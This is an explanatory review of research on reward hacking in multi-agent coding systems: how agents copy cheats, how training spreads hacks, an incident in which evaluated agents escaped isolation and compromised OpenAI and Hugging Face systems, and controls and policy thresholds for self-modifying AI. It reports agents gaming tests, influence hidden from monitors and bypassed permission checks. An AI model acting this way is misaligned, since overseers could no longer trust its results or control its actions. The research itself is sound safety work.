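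Live teammates wrote those records, so the teams that produced cheats may have had problems that tempted everyone. Vaid ruled this out by planting cheats in the record and varying their number:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% cheating rate for gpt-5.6-luna with no cheat to copy is surprisingly high. A likely cause is one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence would also explain why a third of the agents in the live teams cheated in the first round, before they could read any teammate's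 work. Being on a team had little effect by itself. In a later test on a single problem, only 2 of 314 agents in teams of 7 or 256 cheated when the record was empty.

Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission to break the rule, or the cheat may show them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. The effect of the acceptance sentence supports the first reason, because that sentence contains no code to copy. Another result counts against the first reason. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author named, 12 of 60 cheated, up from 4 of 60, and presenting the same cheat as a teammate's accepted work made no difference. Both reasons probably contribute, and how much each matters depends on the set-up.

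Not every model copies the cheats it sees. In all 84 cases where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat.

### Rejections, reviewers and warnings

Labelling a cheat "rejected" made other agents less likely to copy it, but most still did, so permission isn't the whole explanation. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Adding a note that the test was faulty lowered copying from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna.

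Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read each submission. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents learned from them. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated. Removing the rejected cheats from the record might solve this, but Vaid left that test to future research.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. In one experiment, a single teammate's unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Once the cheat was labelled "accepted" in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning when the cheat was unlabelled. Placement also mattered, as a note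 above an honest agent's code in the record, explaining why it had stopped, barely changed the result.

Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

Encouragement from the cheater had no effect, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 of 84 without it. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a similar contrast in a test at the security company Check Point. An agent needed a file from a forbidden folder and could read messages from ten scripted teammates. When teammates argued for breaking the rule, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. When teammates visibly reversed their position, violations rose, from 44% with no reversals to 98% with eight. The test used one model in a scenario that Check Point had tuned so that the agent began undecided, so the percentages are weak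 evidence about ordinary work.

The two experiments differed in whether an agent's written reasoning revealed the influence. Vaid's agents often cited the earlier acceptance as their reason. The Check Point agent never mentioned a teammate in more than 400 violations, so a monitor looking for such mentions would have found nothing.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat.

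On the first of two problems, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Warnings from the planted honest agents reduced that 30% to 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

Not all of this cheating was copied. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents, so most of the cheating in the first round must have started elsewhere. Vaid confirms that some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. Seeing repeated honest failure seems to have made agents look for another way to pass, and copying then increased the number of cheaters.

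On the second problem, nobody cheated in 3,055 submissions. Each network worked on only one problem, so these were not the networks that had cheated on the first. They still contained a planted cheater, but apparently no other agent followed its example. With only two problems, the experiment can't show which result is more typical, and Vaid doesn't explain the difference.

Other experiments tested whether agents that had seen a cheat would cheat again on a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% did, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. In that case, 39% cheated, compared with 32% when the first agent's record had been empty.

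### Hacks that began in training

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, instead trained agents that learned to hack for reward, and then let them work with models that hadn't. They made these source agents in three steps:

1. A small open model read synthetic documents about how tests can be fooled, which described doing so as misaligned.
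2. It had ordinary training in following instructions, with examples of hacking filtered out.
3. It trained by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with a reward for passing a flawed test program.

Hu and colleagues also ran a stricter test program, which the known hacks couldn't pass and which didn't affect the reward. They counted a submission as a hack if it contained a known method, passed the flawed program and failed the strict one. They checked 400 such submissions by hand and confirmed that all were hacks.

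The researchers then gave clean models examples of the source's passing work on other problems, or a memory that both agents added to, or a plan in words. The table shows how often some of these models hacked. The source was based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and the first column used five examples:

| Clean model | Code examples | Shared memory | Plan, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 28.7% | 6.4% |
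| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.0% | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

A model that resists one channel may be vulnerable to another. Llama-3.3-70B never hacked after reading this source's code, but it carried out plans to hack on 16% of problems, and on 40.9% when both the planner and the coder could revise their work after failed attempts. Plans from a clean planner led to almost no hacks in any model.

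Hu and colleagues also passed work along chains of six clean agents, with the source present only at the start. In some chains on hard problems, hacks persisted or became more common after the source had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, comments justifying the hack also accumulated in the code and became more persuasive at later steps. Five examples from the sixth agent then led Qwen3-235B to hack 66.9% of the time, compared with 12.1% for five examples from the original source, a model based on Gemma-3-12B.

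Nobody trained these agents to persuade. The hacks with the most persuasive justifications plausibly survived because later agents copied them most often.

Hacks can also change how a team divides its work. Several models that assigned tasks to coders chose the source more often than they chose a clean version of the same model, because the source's record of passing tests looked better. When another model combined four candidate programs into a final answer, it almost never submitted a hack if an honest candidate had also passed. When no honest candidate had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a hack in 42.7% of cases with the Gemma-based source.

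### Why the model rankings differ

In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied readily and Claude never did. In those by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that copied most, and GPT-5.5 rarely copied. The two studies had no OpenAI or Anthropic model in common, so differences between versions may explain some of the reversal. Hu and colleagues found that Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7, and Vaid tested Opus 5.5, which is newer than both.

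The instructions also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and an approved way to report a faulty test, while the clean agents in the other study had neither. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reports that reward hacking falls significantly when agents are given both a reporting channel and a policy against hacking. Claude Opus 5.5 used its approved reporting method every time, so its result may depend partly on having one.

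Access to test results probably also matters. Vaid's agents could run the visible tests before submitting, while the agents in the table's first column wrote one answer without feedback. When Hu and colleagues let models see their failures and try again, GPT-5.5 hacked on 14.5% of the problems it had first failed if it had seen three examples, and on 24.9% if it had seen ten. This makes its earlier resistance look less secure. But Claude Opus 5 hacked on more than 40% of such problems with either number of examples, so feedback can't explain why Claude ranks worse in one study and better in the other.

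Hu and colleagues caution that a low rate can also mean a model couldn't carry out the hack. That is unlikely for Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test each time. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to run the same models under both sets of instructions.

### When a rare hack becomes common

Honest alternatives seem to hold hacks back, and Hu and colleagues work out how many are needed. In their model, each agent in a chain sees *k* passing programs chosen at random from the previous agent's work. It writes its own programs, and those that pass go to the next agent. Let θ₁ be the chance that an agent hacks when exactly one of its *k* examples is a hack, and let *u*₀ be its chance of passing honestly when none is. If a small share *x* of the passing programs are hacks, the share at the next step is approximately

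*R* × *x*, where *R* = *k*θ₁ / *u*₀

A rare hack spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. The chance that the examples include a hack is about *kx*, so new hacks appear at a rate of *kx*θ₁. Dividing this rate by the rate of honest passes gives the hacks' share of the new pool.

Suppose each agent sees five examples, one hacked example gives a 10% chance of hacking, and 1% of the current pool is hacked. Out of 1,000 attempts:

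| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success rate | 80% | 30% |
| Attempts that see a hacked example | about 50 | about 50 |
| New hacks | 5 | 5 |
| Honest passes | about 800 | about 300 |
| Hacks as a share of passing work | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| *R* | 0.625 | 1.67 |

Both columns have the same number of new hacks, but hard tasks produce less honest work to dilute them, so the next agent is more likely to see one. After three steps, the share of hacks would be about 0.2% on the easy tasks and 4.6% on the hard ones. The dividing line in this example is an honest success rate of 50%.

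The formula applies only while hacks are rare. If agents are much more likely to hack after seeing several hacked examples than after seeing one, a large initial share of hacks can grow even when *R* is below 1. The formula also assumes that agents never hack without an example, and that their chances of hacking and of passing honestly stay the same along the chain.

Hu and colleagues estimated *R* for two Gemini models. On hard tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, *R* was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example came with a justification and below 1 when it didn't. Hacks in those chains spread as justifications became common. They then mixed extra honest programs into the candidates at each step, and predicted that hacks would stop spreading once the extra programs made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacks spread with no extra programs, persisted at 36%, and declined at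 53% and 69%. These results followed the prediction closely, though there were only three chains at each level.

Having a reviewer screen work before the next agent sees it multiplies *R* by the reviewer's acceptance rate for hacks divided by its acceptance rate for honest passing work. In the hard-task example, a reviewer that accepted 95% of honest programs and even 50% of hacks would lower *R* from 1.67 to 0.88, enough to make hacks die out. But the formula assumes that rejected work disappears. In Vaid's experiment, rejected work stayed in the record, and a much stricter reviewer didn't stop the copying.

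Difficult tasks and shared shortcuts also occurred together in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, many about how the evaluation scored their work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the hardest 22%. This fits the idea that shortcuts spread more easily when tasks are hard, but the formula doesn't describe agents deliberately working together,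 as these were.

### If accepted work becomes training data

In both contagion studies, the agents that picked up hacks had fixed weights. Their behaviour changed because of what they had just read, and Vaid's test with written notes suggests that most of the change ends with the conversation. Training on accepted work could make the change last. Vaid calls this an open problem, although there is evidence about part of the process.

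A few hacks in training data written by one model can make some other models hack far more often. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write solutions to arithmetic puzzles whose tests a model could pass by cheating. They kept every solution that passed, a common way to prepare training data, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were hacks. They trained other models to imitate this set, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for passing the tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hadn't learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but after first imitating the set it hacked on 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked after the same training, and the smaller models that also hadn't learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone stayed below 20%.

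We can only infer from these results what would happen in a population that repeatedly trained on its own accepted work. The main change would be that agents might start to hack without seeing an example. Suppose the chance of this rose from zero to 2% on the easy tasks above, while seeing one hacked example still gave a 10% chance of hacking. Hacks would then no longer die out, even though *R* was only 0.625 before. By a rough extension of the same calculation, they would settle at about 5% of passing work, several times the share in Khalifa and colleagues' data. Clearing the shared record wouldn't end the hacking, because the agents would have learned to hack without examples.

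Further rounds of training could make this worse. Khalifa and colleagues found that some models gave up correct solutions as they learned to hack. A fall in honest success raises *R*, so a population that began below the threshold could cross it. Hacking might also fail to spread, either because a model like Llama-3.1-8B never learns to hack or because honest work is plentiful enough to outweigh the hacks.

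Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found models in an earlier training run sometimes received positive rewards after using unintended methods. This is some evidence that training can reward such behaviour by accident, but it doesn't show that the models had learned the methods from one another.

Developers can screen accepted work before training on it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a model reviews programs that have passed their tests, and any program it judges to be a hack earns no reward. But deleting only some of the hacks from the examples a model learns to imitate may achieve little. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), training on 605 examples of hacking raised a model's hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Deleting 151 of those examples before training did not change the score, while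 replacing them with honest answers lowered it by 21 points.

Screening agents' code for hacks may also miss other ways that misalignment spreads. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a misaligned copy's descriptions of itself, and it became misaligned too. The descriptions contained no instructions for a particular task, so a filter that checked only for hacked programs would have missed them.

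## Technical controls on what a self-modifying system may change

Screening accepted work before a model trains on it controls one kind of update. Self-modifying agents also change their instructions, memories, tools and code, and researchers proposed controls for all of these in 2025 and 2026. These proposals all assume that a safety test covers only the version tested. The next update may invalidate the result, so developers have to check each update.

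*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coding agent that completes a repair by bypassing a permission check. If the agent keeps no trace of the trick, the harm ends with that task. If the trick earns a high score and the agent saves it as a skill (a written procedure for reuse), the agent repeats it in later tasks. A model trained on those tasks may learn it too.

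Chen and colleagues, in their survey of safety in self-evolving agents, propose describing every such change with five fields whose initials spell SAVER. For the coding agent, the record might look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | What holds the information | The skill library |
| Adaptation | What the update did | Turned one repair into a general procedure |
| Violation | Which safety property failed | The procedure now applies where nobody gave permission |
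| Exposure | Where the failure became visible | A later task ran a forbidden command |
| Response | What can contain or repair it | Retire the skill and check everything derived from it |

A trick's wording may stay the same while its influence on the agent grows. For example, "the repair skipped the permission check" describes a past event when it is stored in a log, but becomes an instruction when it is stored in a skill. Chen and colleagues therefore treat permission to store something and permission to act on it as separate decisions. They intend SAVER for tracing failures and note that a system without the full record isn't necessarily unsafe.

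An update would meet the main controls in roughly this order:

| Control | Failure it addresses | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what may change | An agent weakens its own checks | Proofs and scripted software tests |
| Evidence before admission | A change fixes one problem and causes another | Experiments |
| Independent check | An agent approves its own mistakes | Experiments |
| Human approval | Automated checks all miss the same fault | Recommendation only |
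| Record of origin | Nobody can trace a fault to its source | Experiments on parts of the idea |
| Staged release | A fault reaches every user at once | Recommendation only |
| Fixed tests on every version | Small losses add up | Use in research, and one software project |
| Rollback | A harmful change gets past everything else | Experiments, with incomplete recovery |

### Limits on what may change

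The agent must not be able to change some parts of the system, above all the controls themselves. Suppose an admission check stops 95 of every 100 harmful updates. If one of the five that get through adds a bad skill, it affects only the tasks that use that skill. But if it rewrites the check so that it stops only 50, ten times as many harmful updates get through from then on, and some of those may weaken the check further.

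*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to systems that keep the language model fixed and rewrite its harness, the software around it that handles prompts, memory, tools and permissions. The agent may revise its own provisional checks, but not the final assessment or the records that determine the result. For robots, the paper also recommends protecting emergency stops and limits on force and speed.

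Chen and colleagues argue that an agent may need to see its permitted tools and its options for stopping or asking for help, but that it should not have write access to the credentials that enforce the rules, the audit logs or the recovery records. They also describe a model by Zhang and Zhang in which every permission has a fixed ceiling that no evidence from the agent can raise. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's authority can't grow under these rules, as long as the monitor sees every action and stays intact.

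Populations add a difficulty because agents can copy or replace themselves. If every copy kept the original's spending limit, ten copies could spend ten times as much. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) sets out 32 test cases for keeping authority constant through such changes. The failures it counts include new versions that approve their own activation and old versions that keep acting alongside their replacements. The cases are scripted, so they test the authorisation software and not how evolving agents behave.

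Even if a boundary prevents an agent from editing an assessment, the agent can still learn to game it, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

### Evidence before admission

Fixing the problem at hand is weak evidence that an update is safe. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent proposed 2,306 new rules for itself over 16 runs, and the system rejected 1,062 of them. It based 383 of the rejections on replays of earlier cases. In 211 of those, the rule improved on the failure that had prompted it but damaged behaviour that the system protects, so a gate that tested only the original failure would have admitted it.

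However, each validation round covered at most two protected cases. A rule that breaks one protected case in ten would pass a two-case check 81% of the time.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (*When Self-Evolution Backfires*, 2026) had an agent save skills over five rounds of command-line tasks. Without a gate, the agent's success rate peaked in the third round and ended only 2 points above the first. Faulty skills misled the agent directly, and it also consulted them when writing new ones. With a gate, its success rate rose every round and ended at 72%, 10 points above the ungated agent's best, with about a fifth as many skills.

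The gate hides new skills from the agent until they pass three checks:

- A program confirms that the skill has the required format.
- The agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill, which must not lower its success rate.
- A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.

Skills that pass then join the active set one at a time, and only if they improve the agent's performance when combined with the skills already there. This last step catches skills that are harmless on their own but give conflicting advice. But the experiment measured task success, so it doesn't show how well the gate stops useful but unsafe skills.

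Fourteen tasks are also a small sample, and the gate reuses them. Wei and colleagues derive how much evidence a gate would need to make any false improvement unlikely. If a system considers *K* candidates in each of *T* rounds, tests them on *m* fresh tasks per round and accepts a probability δ of ever admitting a change that doesn't help, then a candidate's measured improvement must exceed

√(2 ln(*KT*/δ) / *m*)

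With eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, a δ of 5% and 2,000 fresh tasks per round, a candidate must improve by more than about 10 percentage points to be admitted. Reliably admitting a 2-point improvement would take about 52,000 fresh tasks per round. With 14 tasks and 15 candidates in each of five rounds, the threshold is above 100 points, so no candidate could pass.

The formula is deliberately cautious, which can stop progress. In a simulated pushing task described in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), Ma and Wu gave two gates the same stream of updates. The gate with a conservative bound admitted none, while the gate with a less conservative statistical test admitted 31.6% with 2,000 trials per stage. In separate runs, adopting every update produced better learning than either gate did. Whether a gate is worth the lost learning depends on how much harm a wrongly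 admitted update could do.

A gate can also miss a growing risk because of how it combines its measurements. The gate in *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) compares the highest risk in any category before and after an update. Suppose an update lowers an assistant's privacy risk from 10% to 9% but raises its financial risk from 4% to 8%. The update passes this comparison because the highest risk has fallen, even though financial risk has doubled. The gate also has a veto for persistent severe cases, which may or may not catch the increase.

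### Why a second evaluator may not be independent

An agent that tests its own updates will miss the faults it doesn't recognise, so most proposals involve a separate evaluator. Suppose the agent's own check and a second evaluator each miss 10% of harmful updates. Only 1% get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 10% do if both overlook exactly the same faults, in which case the second check adds nothing. Gong and colleagues warn that a different verifier isn't necessarily independent when evaluators share blind spots, as the judges in Zhou's experiments did.

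Evaluators can also fail together when they rely on the same information. Chen and colleagues describe a study, *When Context Gets Root*, in which automatic reviewers classified an action as high-risk but approved it anyway. The software that assembled their information had presented an attacker's text as the user's explicit wish. Replacing the reviewers with different models might not have changed the decision.

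Checking a self-modification against separate evidence matters as much as using a separate model to check it. Gong and colleagues recommend held-out tests, isolated execution and an approver that the update can't modify or replace. Shang and colleagues used three checks, which examine format, behaviour and meaning, so one misleading sentence is less likely to get past them all. Removing any of the three lowered the agent's performance, and removing the held-out tasks lowered it most.

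### ANCHOR, an outside supervisor

Shi and colleagues tested a more continuous form of outside checking with ANCHOR, which adds a supervising model to existing proposer-and-solver systems. At each training step:

1. The supervisor, a fixed model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, reviews the proposer's tasks and the solver's plans, reasoning and outputs. It also receives statistics on how often the solver's answers passed the system's own check.
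2. It describes errors, risks and wasted effort, but gives no correct answers or repaired code.
3. A language model summarises these comments and adds them to the instructions that the proposer and solver receive at the next step.

The supervisor can ask for a retry, but Shi and colleagues do not describe any power to veto a change to the weights, so ANCHOR works mainly by giving advice.

The experiments compared ANCHOR with ordinary self-training and with self-training under a fixed prompt, which contained the same general safety instructions but no feedback. Each safety column in the table lists figures for ordinary self-training, the fixed prompt and ANCHOR, in that order. The last two columns give ANCHOR's effect relative to ordinary self-training, in percentage points.

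| Self-trained model | Attack success | Resistance to reward hacking | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 3B coder | 24.1 / 23.5 / 22.5% | 58.5 / 56.1 / 58.5% | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Absolute Zero, 7B | 19.7 / 19.6 / 19.1% | 36.6 / 41.5 / 46.3% | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| Absolute Zero, 7B coder | 21.1 / 19.7 / 16.2% | 53.7 / 58.5 / 61.0% | +1.5 | −1.6 |
| Absolute Zero, 14B coder | 15.6 / 15.0 / 13.9% | 65.9 / 68.3 / 70.7% | +0.3 | +0.4 |
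| R-Zero, 4B | 16.0 / 14.1 / 10.0% | 29.3 / 39.0 / 53.7% | +1.3 | −1.8 |
| R-Zero, 8B | 12.8 / 11.2 / 7.9% | 34.1 / 43.9 / 73.2% | −0.9 | +0.2 |

ANCHOR lowered attack success in all six models, by 3.3 points on average. The fixed prompt alone achieved about 1 point of that reduction. Resistance to reward hacking rose in five models and stayed the same in the sixth. The reward-hacking test has only 41 cases, so some of the gains amount to two or three cases, but the largest R-Zero model resisted reward hacking in 16 more cases.

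The supervisor didn't always restore the safety that self-training had removed. Attacks on the 3B coder succeeded 15.6% of the time before self-training and 22.5% of the time after self-training with ANCHOR. On SALAD-Bench, the coder's share of unsafe responses rose from 23.0% to 47.1% under ordinary self-training, and to 46.3% with the supervisor.

ANCHOR had little overall effect on capability. Coding improved in four models and mathematics in three, but only the 14B coder improved at both. The average changes were +0.4 points in coding and −0.2 in mathematics. These results support using a supervisor to improve safety with little loss of skill, but they don't show that it makes agents more capable. Each score is an average of three evaluation runs, so the scores don't measure how much results would vary if the models were trained again.

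The most useful feedback was the statistics on checked answers, which depended least on the supervisor's opinion. In tests on two models, removing these statistics lowered the combined results by 14.3% on average, while removing feedback on any other stage lowered them by 1.7% to 6.2%. Reviewing only 30% to 40% of the material gave nearly the full benefit, and stronger supervisors helped only modestly. Supervision made each training step at most 16% longer in the five models that Shi and colleagues timed.

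A supervisor can also give bad advice. GPT-5.3-Codex checked a sample of the comments and rated about 8% of them incorrect. Because ANCHOR leaves the original training procedure in place, an agent can ignore good advice and still earn its usual rewards.

### Human approval and its cost

Automated checks may all miss the same fault, which is the main reason to require a person's approval. Wei and colleagues recommend that qualified professionals authorise consequential changes to systems in clinics and public services. If this rule applied to every update, thirty agents that each made one update an hour would require 720 reviews a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 120 hours, which would fill eight-hour shifts for 15 people.

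Checking a random 5% reduces the load to 36 updates and six hours. Suppose 1% of updates are harmful, or about seven a day, and reviewers recognise every harmful one they read. They would still miss 19 out of 20, and on about 70% of days they would find none. The harmful updates they missed would continue to influence later ones.

Random checks are much better at revealing a common fault than a rare one. If 10% of updates were harmful, a day's sample would include at least one about 98% of the time. People can therefore use a sample to detect that the process has gone wrong, but not to approve the updates that nobody read.

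An automatic gate that rejected 46% of proposals, as in *Self-Healing Harness*, would cut human review to about 65 hours. Gong and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards for updates with a wider reach. If 4% of updates affected permissions, evaluators or shared tools, people could review all 29 of them in about five hours and check a sample of the rest. The sorting would have to be outside the agent's control, because the agent could otherwise label a risky change as routine.

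Ten minutes is also optimistic for some updates. A person can read a new instruction or a few lines of code, but Wei and colleagues point out that explaining a difference between two versions of a model's weights may take controlled experiments. Neither they nor Gong and colleagues measured how many harmful updates human reviewers would catch.

### Records of origin

When a harmful update gets through, people need to know where it came from and what it has influenced. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends recording, for each change, the model that proposed it, the prompt or memory behind it, the altered code, the versions of the data and evaluator, the test results and the final decision.

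Information about origin can also prevent harm directly. Chen and colleagues describe AuthMem-Bench, which tests whether agents act on memories that have no authority to permit the action. In one system, labelling each memory with its authority reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs of cases, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. Another experiment in their survey, PoisonedEvolution, used a gate that accepted a new skill only if more than one group of sources supported it. The gate blocked all 25 skills supported by a single group, though attackers could evade it by making their contributions look unrelated.

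Records become less useful when information changes form. If an agent condenses ten notes into one rule, it may be impossible to tell which note introduced a mistake. Shang and colleagues found that existing skill libraries don't record which skills an agent had in view when it wrote a new one. Recording this would help, but if the agent had 30 skills in view, all 30 would count as possible sources even if only one mattered.

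### Staged release and fixed tests

Some faults appear only in real use. Gong and colleagues recommend first testing an update in an isolated copy or in a shadow run, where the new version attempts the same work as the current one without affecting anything. Wei and colleagues recommend a staged rollout, in which the update reaches only some users at first. Both measures limit the damage from a fault, but a short trial can easily miss a rare one. If an update causes harm once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it.

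Small losses can add up even when every update passes its approval check, as they did in Feng and colleagues' simulations of medical software. Developers therefore also have to run the same tests on every version and compare the results with those of the original.

Chen and colleagues propose a measure called boundary drift, which is the percentage of an agent's decisions on a fixed set of safety questions that differ from those of the first version. If 12 decisions out of 200 differ, the drift is 6%. The measure doesn't show whether the agent became safer or less safe, so someone still has to look at the 12 cases.

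*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a working software project whose developers repeated their original safety checks, unchanged, at six further releases as the system gained long-term memory, parallel tools, teams of sub-agents and finally the ability to modify itself. The paper criticises developers whose only evidence that a guardrail works is the system's own grading.

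Fixed tests become less complete as agents find new ways to fail. In another example from Gong and colleagues, tests for bypassed permissions would miss a coding agent that learned to alter its test software instead. Developers can add a test for the new behaviour, but they also need to run it on saved earlier versions to tell whether the latest update caused the problem or an older version already had it undetected.

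### Rollback

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state after a harmful update has taken effect. It works best when the fault is still in one place, such as a single edit to an agent's instructions. Chen and colleagues describe SafeEvolve, which retires skills once their measured risk crosses a threshold. In the tested runs, the agents never retrieved a retired skill, but this doesn't show that SafeEvolve repaired other skills the agents had derived from the retired ones.

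The descendants of a faulty skill can carry most of the damage. When Shang and colleagues deleted the skills they had identified as faulty from the ungated agent's library, the agent recovered only 17% of its lost performance. It had been able to see the faulty skills when it wrote later ones, and the same bad reasoning survived in them. Deleting every descendant would remove more of that reasoning, but it would also remove useful skills.

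Chen and colleagues recommend isolating a faulty item and recording its connections before deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find other items derived from it. Gong and colleagues recommend letting the agent resume learning after a repair and then testing it again, since a fault may return. Even then, developers can be confident only about the derived items they found and tested.

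Restoring an old version of an agent can also restore permissions that people have since withdrawn. If an administrator revokes an agent's access to a database on Monday, a rollback to Sunday's version might bring the access back. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* counts reissuing old permissions as a safety failure, so the system has to keep the current list of permissions separate from the saved versions.

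Rollback also can't reverse what an agent has done outside the software. It won't repair an object a robot has crushed, recall data an agent has sent to a stranger or give a patient back a missed chance of treatment. For actions with such consequences, Wei and colleagues recommend authorisation checks and physical or spending limits that apply before the agent acts.

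## Thresholds and laws for AI that improves itself

The controls in the previous section work only if developers choose to use them. A company policy or a law could require them to, but it would have to cover training inside a company, often before there is a product to inspect. Each rule therefore has to reveal when a population of agents is training on its own signals and give someone a way to stop them.

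### Where routine development ends

Policymakers discuss AI that improves itself under the term "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that people might also ask each new system to refine the definition of "better". The evaluator would then change along with the system it evaluates.

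Developers already use AI to build AI, so a rule has to separate ordinary practice from the thing it is meant to restrict. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy nonprofit, asks how to make that separation and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* describes one scheme with three stages:

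1. AI writes code, analyses results and suggests improvements, while people set the goals, check the results and apply the changes.
2. AI repeats a whole research cycle of proposing ideas, running experiments and evaluating them.
3. AI also selects the improvements and decides what to work on next, and the improved system develops its successor.

Anthropic came close to the second stage when nine copies of its model Claude spent five days proposing and testing ideas for alignment research. People still set the research problem and the evaluation method.

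Only the third stage is recursive self-improvement in the strong sense, and there is no public evidence that any system has reached it. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu et al., 2026), concludes that in limited settings some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that studies don't yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. However, Sarma et al. also note that leading laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research is done by AI, so a closed loop inside a company could go unreported.

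The three stages also fit self-training poorly. Absolute Zero's model wrote its own tasks, but it didn't choose its training algorithm or design a successor. A rule that applied only to the third stage would not cover this kind of training or the loss of refusals that came with it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under it, Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated AI research in either of two cases:

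- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has seen without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

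Twice the rate means two years of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years give a gain of 81 times. If computing power still only triples in that one year, efficiency has to improve 27 times to reach 81, which is three normal years of progress on algorithms.

This threshold measures the speed of a company's progress, so it is only loosely connected to where training signals come from. A company could cross it with AI assistants that make human researchers faster, while people still choose every task and reward. A population of agents could also write all its own tasks and become less safe without speeding up the company's progress enough to cross the threshold.

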